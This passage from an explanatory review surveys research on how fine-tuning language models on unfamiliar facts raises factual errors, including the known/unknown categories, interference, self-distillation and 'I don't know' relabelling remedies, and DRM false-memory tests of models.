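Accuracy is in per cent, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s count the known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. The line predicts an accuracy of about 44% for a model that has learned a set of entirely known facts, and about 29% for one that has learned a set of entirely Unknown facts. The measured accuracy for the Unknown set was 25.8%, so the line slightly underestimates the damage there.

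The next table shows the results when all the training examples came from one category. "Stopped early" means training stopped at the pass with the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions.

| Training examples | All questions, stopped early | All questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
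| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes through the Unknown examples, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions it had answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning.

MaybeKnown examples were better training material than HighlyKnown ones. They raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for HighlyKnown examples, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model to use facts it recalls unreliably, as well as how to format an answer. The natural mixture did just as well when training stopped early, so a developer who stops in time may not need to sort the examples.

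Accuracy also fell on question types that were not in the training set, by up to six points, compared with up to 14 for the trained types. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places, for instance, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of answering without a basis, but interference between new facts and old ones could also cause the drop.

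### Lost accuracy is not the same as invention

The experiment measured accuracy rather than hallucination, the subject of the paper's title. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, and the model got nearly all of those wrong however it was trained. It answered every question unless the researchers had taught it to say "I don't know". It was therefore already fabricating answers to almost every Unknown question, so the experiment could not have detected an increase.

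The decline came from questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues call these errors hallucinations "w.r.t. the model's pre-existing knowledge", and they don't distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it can no longer retrieve. Their result implies that the chatbot becomes more likely to give the wrong birthplace for an engineer it used to get right, not that it becomes more likely to invent one for Ferrante. Since they report how many answers were wrong but not what those answers were, we can't tell from the experiment whether a schema supplied them.

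### Where the guesses come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model says when it lacks the answer. They reasoned that a model has little to go on when it meets an unfamiliar question in fine-tuning, but can still reduce its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do is a blind guess:

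$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

This is the single distribution over answers, $P$, that minimizes the total loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the model uses it for every unfamiliar example, where $s_i$ is the answer attached to example $i$. In ordinary fine-tuning, $P$ matches how often each answer appears among those examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, assigning probability 1/2 to each gives an average loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Spreading the probability equally over A, B, C and D gives $\ln 4\approx1.39$.

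The researchers tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 2 7B on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. In both sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were always B or C in the second. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set drifted towards choosing all four letters equally, and the model trained on the second drifted towards choosing only B and C.

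If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, both ways of guessing are wrong 75% of the time. The models would then make equally many errors on questions where they have to guess because they lack the knowledge. Their fine-tuning examples would affect only which wrong answers they give.

Fine-tuning can also determine whether a model guesses at all. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. This pattern depended on which training questions had that answer. A control model trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, attached to randomly chosen questions, declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

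The blind guess can't fully explain what models fabricate. Its formula doesn't depend on the question, so a model would guess the same birthplaces for a Ferrante and an O'Brien. But when Wang and colleagues trained models on fictitious people, the models' guesses varied with the surname. A model probably uses any pattern it can find in an unfamiliar question and guesses from the overall frequencies when it finds none. Multiple-choice letters offer hardly any pattern, so they are good for testing the blind guess but don't show how models guess birthplaces. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and that their account doesn't cover these well.

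They also trained models by reinforcement learning under two scoring schemes. In both, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Declining to answer lost 3 points in the first scheme and scored 0 in the second. Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining in the first scheme, while in the second a model should answer only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. On unfamiliar questions, the models learned to guess under the first scheme and to decline under the second. The first scheme is equivalent to the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for fabrication, so this experiment supplies the comparison that their argument lacked, though for only one small model.

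Longer answers are harder to score, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to do it. Some claims are unfamiliar to the reward model too, and it tends to give them whatever score unfamiliar claims had in its training. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. Another, trained on text from Llama 2 7B itself, learned to score unfamiliar claims low because most of them were false in that text.

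| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | Reward model trained on Llama's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts in biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| True facts in plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the more cautious scores improved partly by saying less. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a furry yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The more cautious model wrote one sentence about short films with puppets, in which only "short films" was wrong.

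### New facts that turn up in the wrong place

A model can fabricate by applying a newly learned fact where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short, mostly strange texts, one text per experiment. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion, writing, for example, that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

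There were 1,320 texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan" or "electrician". To measure leakage, the researchers took prompts on the same theme as the keyword and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

$$S=\text{average over prompts }j\text{ of }\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid j)}$$

A large $S$ doesn't always mean frequent errors. If a keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, $S$ is 100, but the model will still hardly ever produce it. Sun and colleagues did find that the models produced the keywords more often as their probabilities rose.

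Keywords tended to leak when they were surprising in the original text, meaning that the model had given them a probability below about one in 1,000. Above that level, they leaked very little. The pattern also held among the 110 texts that shared each keyword. The starting probability from which leakage was measured was the same for those texts, so the pattern can't be fully explained by rare words having more room to rise. Three presentations of a text, with 20 training steps between them, were enough to produce it.

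The researchers found further evidence by rewriting 48 of the texts that leaked most, adding intermediate ideas to make the keyword less surprising. This reduced leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the weights reduced leakage even more in PaLM 2, by a median of 96%, although Sun and colleagues can't explain why.

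These errors don't fit the schema explanation well, because sand is not typically vermilion and the word came from one recent text. General knowledge still influenced the type of answer, since "vermilion" leaked mostly into questions about colour and much less into questions about jobs or countries.

### Which facts and tasks suffer most

Researchers can rarely tell exactly which facts a model has seen in real training data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They drew known facts for fine-tuning from half of this group, test questions from the other half, and unfamiliar facts from the remaining 1,000 people.

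Fine-tuning the model on unfamiliar birth years and known facts of the other three types lowered its accuracy on birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. The results were similar when one of the other types was unfamiliar instead. On average, accuracy on the unfamiliar type fell by about 54% in relative terms, while accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 3%. Known examples of those types in the training set probably protected them. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions, which had no such protection, fell by about 18%.

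Dang and colleagues also varied the share of unfamiliar facts within one type. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy declined gradually at first and then steeply. When they removed those known facts, accuracy dropped sharply even with few unfamiliar facts. A training set with a low overall share of unfamiliar facts can therefore sharply reduce accuracy if all its facts of one type are unfamiliar. But removing the known facts also gives the model less practice on that kind of question, which may explain part of the difference.

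In other experiments, the unfamiliar facts appeared only in one reasoning task, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd. The damage was worst on that task, and it spread more to plain factual questions than to other reasoning tasks. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the test questions and found that the damage depended much more on similar wording than on similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% when the wording stayed similar but the meaning changed, for instance from odd to even, and by only 6.7% when the meaning stayed the same but the wording changed a lot.

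These losses may differ in size for facts learned in pre-training. The model had only just learned about the invented people, and even the undamaged version answered only about half of the test questions. In a repeat of the experiment with real facts, accuracy on the unfamiliar type fell by 37% instead of 54%.

### Practical advice

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, but no fixed number of passes is reliably safe. Gekhman and colleagues could usually train for at least five passes before accuracy declined, while Dang and colleagues found large losses after one. A safer method is to set aside questions that the model can already answer, test it on them regularly, and stop when accuracy falls. This is harder when the training covers many tasks, because the best stopping point may differ for each. Early stopping also works by leaving most of the unfamiliar facts unlearned, so it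 doesn't help when the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach those facts.

Developers can also remove unfamiliar examples or relabel them "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling on a training set in which half the examples were Unknown. The table gives percentages of all test questions, calculated from their figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
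| Relabelled, stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| Original answers, after 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| Relabelled, after 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions but also about seven correct ones, which is worthwhile wherever errors matter. It also made the stopping point much less important. But developers have to sort the facts again for each model, because different models know different facts. In a long answer, where only one detail may be unfamiliar, they would have to rewrite the text around that detail.

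If the training set has to include unfamiliar facts, it helps to finish training with familiar ones. Dang and colleagues found that when known facts made up the last 20% of training, accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. Finishing with known facts helped even with types of fact that the last 20% didn't include.

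Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples is sensible but not completely safe. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models only on these examples. Afterwards, Qwen2-7B never gave the correct answer as its most likely one for 9% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown. The figure was 1% for Llama 3 8B. Retesting without any fine-tuning produced no such losses, so chance doesn't explain them.

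### Which results hold for other models

Gekhman and colleagues got their main result from a single model, but it has since been reproduced in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. A technique called self-distillation cut that loss to about two points. Two models with seven and eight billion weights ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts, and lost about 18 or 19 points on MaybeKnown facts. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly corrupted the facts their small models had already stored.

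| Finding | Models | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar facts lowers accuracy on known ones | PaLM 2-S; Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 7B and 32B; Qwen3 8B; Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 1B | Gekhman and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues; Dang and colleagues |
| MaybeKnown examples work best | PaLM 2-S | Gekhman and colleagues |
| Relabelling unfamiliar examples makes a model decline more selectively | PaLM 2-S; Llama 2 7B | Gekhman and colleagues; Kang and colleagues |
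| Guesses match the answers to unfamiliar training examples | Llama 2 7B | Kang and colleagues |
| Surprising new facts leak into other answers | PaLM 2 XS and S; Gemma 2B; Llama 7B | Sun and colleagues |

Li and colleagues applied the four categories to two more models, but they didn't compare training on one category with training on another, so the only evidence for the advantage of MaybeKnown examples still comes from PaLM 2-S.

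Most of these experiments used far more unfamiliar facts than a normal training set would contain. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 ordinary instructions with sample responses, some of which happened to include facts. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best level any version reached, but only 2.6 points below where the model had started. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a developer who isn't trying to add facts.

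None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest model of known size, Qwen2.5-32B, lost 74% of its accuracy on the unfamiliar type after one pass, compared with 52% for the 1.5B version. Dang and colleagues trained the two with different settings, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models lose more accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size.

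## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it worse at recalling unrelated facts that it knew well. For example, learning which counties obscure villages are in can make a model worse at saying where Milan is. Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations.

One explanation is that the model picks up a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, as *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) argues. If this habit causes the damage, any set of unfamiliar facts should do about equal harm, whatever their subject.

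The model might instead run out of storage capacity. Its weights can hold only a limited amount of information, so a nearly full model has to overwrite old facts to store new ones. If this is the cause, the damage should spread across all kinds of old facts and grow with the number of new facts.

The remaining explanation is *interference*, in which one stored item disturbs another that resembles it. Learning about a new city would damage what the model knows about similar cities and leave most other facts intact. A model could have all three problems at once, but the explanations make predictions that differ enough to test.

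### A million invented cities

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B which country each one was in. They made some of the names by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena". The other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random, with the countries spread about evenly. They trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts, then tested it on real places it had known beforehand that were not in the training set.

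The model learned all the new facts in every version of the experiment. Its accuracy on the known facts fell by 39 percentage points with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, regardless of how many there were.

A lack of room can't easily explain this difference, because a million identifiers should take up about as much room as a million names. A general habit of answering doesn't explain it either, since both versions rewarded the model equally often for stating something it had no basis for. The type of new answer made little difference. Learning a million name-like places lowered performance on old facts by 38 to 41 points whether the researchers paired them with real countries, invented country names or random labels, and learning a million identifiers lowered it by about 4 points with all three.

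Identifiers are so unlike names that the model might treat questions about them as a separate task. To check whether the degree of similarity matters, the researchers made two intermediate kinds of place by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like place's name with pieces of identifiers. They also measured the cosine similarity between the untrained model's representations of each kind and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

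| Kind of invented place | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with the similarity, and because the researchers measured similarity before any fine-tuning, the training can't have produced the ranking.

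Training on name-like places also changed how the model represented real ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the model's activity at the end of each known place's name before and after training. In all versions, drift rose to about 5% during the first pass through the data, while the model was learning the format of the questions. It then stayed there for random identifiers but rose to about 11% for name-like places. The known places also moved relative to one another, so the drift was not just a shift of the whole group.

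Lack of capacity can cause forgetting in models that are small for the amount of text they have learned from, though it wasn't the main cause of the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models with six million weights on English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish. They penalised any change in the models' predictions on text that the models had generated themselves. A model that had first seen 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing any English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

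### How Bergadena can move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain why similarity matters with a simplified model of memory, called an *associative memory*. It gives each possible answer $y$ to a question about a subject $x$ a score:

$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}Wk_x,\qquad W=\sum_{x}u_{f(x)}k_x^{\top}$$

Here $k_x$ is the *key* for subject $x$, the list of numbers that represents a subject such as Milan. The direction $u_y$ represents an answer $y$, such as Italy, and $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. Each fact adds one term to the same memory, $W$. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

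Because the facts share this memory, changing it for one subject changes the scores for others. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes Milan's scores by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan})=\eta\,\big[u_y\cdot(u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u)\big]\,\big[k_{\text{Bergadena}}\cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The first bracket is positive for Greece and negative for answers that the model wrongly expected. The second is the overlap between the two keys, and it determines how much of the change reaches Milan.

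Suppose the model initially gives Bergadena a 50% chance of being in Italy and a 10% chance of being in Greece. If the answer directions have length one and are at right angles, the first bracket is $1-0.1=0.9$ for Greece and $-0.5$ for Italy. Let the step size be 0.2, and let Milan's key overlap by 0.7 with Bergadena's and by 0.1 with the identifier's. For simplicity, we assume the model starts with the same expectations about both places.

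| | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece | Italy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After one step on Bergadena | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| After one step on Loc_fcfb46ee | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

If every step had the same effect, Greece would overtake Italy as the model's answer for where Milan is after four steps on Bergadena, but only after 22 on the identifier, even though none of those steps involve Milan.

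With thousands of invented places, some push Milan towards Greece, others towards Peru, and a few back towards Italy. These pushes partly cancel, so the damage grows more slowly than the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$\Pr(\text{forget})\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j^2$$

where $m$ is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, $\rho_j$ is the old key's overlap with the key of new fact $j$, $M$ is the number of new facts and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The function $g$ falls as the quantity in brackets rises. A fact is therefore safer if the model was confident about it and more at risk if the new facts include many similar subjects. This fits the finding that fine-tuning did more damage to facts the models recalled unreliably, which presumably had smaller leads.

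The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, which the drift measurements contradict. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the invented places shared a limited list of countries. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and use the formula only to predict which conditions do more damage.

Even some of those predictions fail if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. For a million identifiers, $S$ would be at least $1{,}000{,}000\times0.45^2\approx200{,}000$. For 10,000 name-like places, it would be about $10{,}000\times0.71^2\approx5{,}000$. The identifiers should then have done far more damage than the name-like places, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a loss of 10.3.

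Much of that 0.45 may be harmless similarity. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related memory model in which all keys share a component. Each new fact shifts every old one through this component, but the shifts largely cancel when the new answers are spread across all the possible ones, as the countries roughly were. Only similarity specific to particular places would then do lasting damage. The explanation could therefore still be right, but testing it would require measuring that specific similarity separately.

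### Two ways to limit the damage

If new facts do their damage by changing the scores of old answers, it should help to limit those changes. In *self-distillation*, Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and then freeze a copy of it as a "teacher". They continue training the original on known and unfamiliar facts together, minimising

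$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the model when its probabilities differ from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty applies only to the training questions, yet it also protects facts those questions don't cover.

The table compares this with other methods on real questions, half of them about unfamiliar facts. Accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at about 93% in ordinary fine-tuning.

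| Method | Unfamiliar facts learned | Final accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Best method that limits changes to the weights | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without unfamiliar facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the loss of old facts, but the model learned slightly fewer new facts, a drop of just over one per hundred. Developers also have to run the teacher throughout training and choose the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty protected more old facts but slowed the learning of new ones.

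In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each point was enough to protect the old facts. Applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The damage therefore seems to occur among plausible competing answers, as the Milan example would suggest.

The other remedy is to train only the *attention layers*, which move information between tokens, and to freeze the *feed-forward layers*, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. This protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained other parts of the model, it again forgot more when it learned more. Training one part of the feed-forward layers, for example, taught the model 24% of the unfamiliar facts and left its accuracy on known facts at 88%. They write in an appendix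 that training all the attention weights is not restrictive enough to prevent forgetting, but their measurements show that it works about as well as training any single group of them.

Both methods also worked on the set of 15,000 instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on that set had lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, whereas self-distillation raised it by about three points and attention-only training by about four. Attention-only training also made the model more helpful, but by less than the other two methods. A judge preferred the original model's responses to reference answers about 39% of the time. This rose to 47% after attention-only training, 51% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52% after self-distillation. The last two figures are effectively equal, because the judge saw only 200 responses per model and scores for the same model varied by one or two points between runs.

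### Does a guessing habit also play a part?

The held-out questions in the invented-city experiment all concern facts the model knew. The habit explanation mainly predicts that the model will also become more willing to answer questions whose answers it never knew. Neither this experiment nor Gekhman and colleagues' results can show whether that happened.

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this with two chat models of seven and eight billion weights, after checking that both could decline questions they couldn't answer. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts or on news from after the models' training. After ordinary fine-tuning, human judges found that neither model admitted ignorance on any of the unanswerable test questions. For example, Llama 3 8B originally replied that it wasn't aware of Kevin Farrell announcing a death on 21 April 2025. One fine-tuned version answered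 that Farrell had announced Ringo Starr's death, when he had actually announced Pope Francis's.

Unfamiliar claims seem to cause at least some of this. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same training set. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but they differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. The researchers then asked the three fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

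| Share of claims already known | Requests declined | Claims supported by evidence, when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The answers with unfamiliar claims contained fewer claims on average, which might explain part of the difference. But the number of refusals in training was the same each time, so the models were not simply copying the refusal rate in the examples. After training on answers that included unfamiliar facts, a lack of knowledge apparently no longer led the model to decline.

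A guessing habit and interference can therefore both result from the same training. The habit could even explain part of the Bergadena result if it spreads to similar inputs. A model that has guessed countries for thousands of name-like places might start guessing Milan's country too, while a model trained on identifiers might guess only for identifiers. Shen and colleagues' remedy gives this idea some support. One part of the remedy replaces the subject of each training question with an invented name and penalises the model if its response differs from the original model's. Used alone, this part raised admissions of ignorance from zero back to 63%. Freezing most of the weights raised them to 81%, and combining the two raised them to 95%. However, the original model usually declines questions about invented people, so the penalty may simply have trained the new model to decline.

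The drift measurements show that learning name-like places changes how the model represents real ones, but either interference or a habit that spreads by similarity could cause this. Shen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning also made the model's activity on questions it couldn't answer look like its activity on questions it could. The success of self-distillation fits both explanations too, because keeping a model close to its earlier probabilities should suppress a new habit as well as interference.

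Kaplan and colleagues report only the number of wrong answers, but the answers themselves would be more informative. If interference is the cause, the model should tend to put Milan in the countries it learned for the invented places most similar to Milan, whereas guesses would show no such pattern. Researchers could also take a model that can say "I don't know", teach it either name-like places or identifiers, and then ask it about real villages absent from its training data. If learning name-like places made the model much more likely to answer than learning identifiers did, the habit of answering must spread by similarity.

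Another of Kaplan and colleagues' results fits none of the three explanations well. When they trained the model only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on held-out facts it could barely recall fell from about 16% to below 5%. The training included no new facts that could interfere with the held-out ones, take up room or reward guessing. They suggest that practising easy recall may have made difficult recall harder.

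### Are the old facts erased?

A fact that a model no longer produces may still be in its weights. Palit and colleagues taught a small model about two groups of invented people, A and B, drawing each group's hometowns and other attributes from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people with attributes from B's list. The model's recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

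In their explanation, the model first learns that the new answers all come from B's list, which shifts every old fact towards that list and hides A's answers. The shift shrinks once the model has learned the new people individually. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared. In OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion weights, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back most of the hidden facts without retraining, but it also made the model worse at recalling the new ones.

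O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found traces of forgotten facts by another method. They taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3 4B, one after another, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled. When they trained each fact by repeating one statement, the model later answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. After the repeated-statement training, the model could no longer answer any question about many of the facts. Yet for a typical one of these, a plain statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

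These experiments suggest that fine-tuning leaves some facts stored but hard to recall ("lost keys"), as well as some not stored at all ("empty shelves"). They also complicate the case for interference. When O'Neill and colleagues tried to make successive weight updates overlap less, retention barely improved, though the updates had barely overlapped to begin with, so there was little to gain. In a separate test, retention depended almost entirely on whether the *later* facts came with varied examples, which a theory based only on similarity between subjects wouldn't predict. Three other forms of distillation preserved less than ordinary training on varied examples, but they used a teacher that was shown the new fact, so they don't directly test Kaplan and colleagues' method.

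The invented-city experiment used only a model with 1.5 billion weights, though Kaplan and colleagues found that self-distillation also worked in models with seven and eight billion. Their formula predicts less forgetting in models with more dimensions, other things being equal, but nobody has tested this in a frontier model.

### Neither a gap nor a schema

If a fine-tuned model puts Milan in Greece, the error would come from particular facts it learned correctly about other places. A simple knowledge gap doesn't explain the error, because the model once had the fact about Milan and may still have it. A schema doesn't explain it either. The invented places in the training data got their countries at random, so the data contained no general rule that places with names like Milan's are in Greece.

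Interference therefore only partly supports the strong reconstruction view, which holds that patterns displace facts a model has stored. Kaplan and colleagues show that learning can disrupt stored facts on a large scale, but this disruption does not require a pattern.

In an associative memory, though, interference and a schema differ only in degree. Suppose the researchers had put every invented place with a name like Bergadena in Greece. The effects on Milan would then have added up instead of partly cancelling, and the model would have put any new place with a similar name in Greece too. Similarly, learning about one Ferrante from Naples slightly raises the score of "Naples" for every other Ferrante, and learning about hundreds would produce what looks like general knowledge about the surname.

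## Do language models have false memories like those of people?

Researchers have given language models the DRM lists that lead people to remember hearing "sleep" when no one said it. Most models rarely or never make this mistake while the list is in their context, but some make it nearly every time once researchers delete the record that lets them look back at the exact words. This fits part of fuzzy-trace theory. However, these experiments test memory for text the model has just read. Ferrante's birthplace would have to be stored in the weights, where the comparison with human memory is much harder to test.

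### Word lists in the context

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists, 120 words in all. The model then labelled 48 test words "old" or "new", including the critical lures for those lists. In one version, the model solved maths problems before the test, as the students in the original experiment did.

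In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) put 12 lists in the first message of a chat and then asked six open models about 168 words, one at a time. They repeated this with 30 versions of the prompt. The table compares both experiments with the students' answers after arithmetic. (For the students, the last column gives lures from lists they had not heard.)

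| | List words accepted | Critical lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roediger and McDermott's students | 65% | 72% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

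GPT-4.1's errors go in the same direction as the human effect but differ greatly in size, though Cao and colleagues call them highly consistent with it. The students accepted lures slightly more often than words on the list, while GPT-4.1 accepted list words almost nine times as often as lures. It accepted 11.4% of lures, or about one of the eight in each test, and accepted unrelated words nearly half as often as lures. Cao and colleagues also credit the model with human-like generalisation, but they measure this by the same false acceptances, so it isn't separate evidence. Two smaller models in the study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, recognised every list word and rejected every lure.

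Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest illusion in the table, accepting a fifth of the lures and no unrelated words. Qwen2 7B accepted more lures, but it accepted as many unrelated words as lures, so it probably tended to say that any word was on the list. The larger model in each family made hardly any of these errors, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to the illusion.

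The likely reason is that a list in the context remains readable word for word. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *The Price of Meaning* for Qwen2.5 7B, which rejected the lures for all 24 lists they tried. It also explains why the maths problems made no difference to GPT-4.1, which recognised every list word with or without them. Arithmetic stops a person from rehearsing the words, but the list stays in a model's context. Testing a model this way is like testing a person who still has the list in hand. De Langis and colleagues themselves call the comparison with human memory inherently flawed.

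### When every part is familiar

An exact record in the context helps only if the model uses it. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 980 statements, each placing an object in a location, both with invented names. Some objects and locations appeared in only one statement, others in as many as 20. The model then had to distinguish the pairs it had seen from new pairings of the same objects and locations.

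As the number of statements per item rose from one to 20, false acceptances of recombined pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. Recognition of studied pairs stayed near its ceiling, going from 97.0% to 98.8%. The researchers also calculated a score for each pair $q$ from the model's output probabilities:

$$a(q)=\log\frac{P(\text{old}\mid q)}{P(\text{new}\mid q)}$$

A score of zero means the model finds "old" and "new" equally likely. The average for recombined pairs rose from −4.7, or odds of about 110 to 1 against "old", to roughly zero. The average for studied pairs also rose, from 6.6 to 8.3. So the model still recognized the studied pairs, but on average it no longer rejected the recombined ones.

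This result helps choose between theories of human memory. In spreading activation theories, an item divides a fixed amount of activation among all the facts it belongs to, so true pairs should get weaker as the number of facts grows. Global matching models add up a test item's resemblance to everything in memory, so false pairs should get stronger, as they did here. People show some of this pattern. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts per item went from one to four, with no consistent decline in true recognition.

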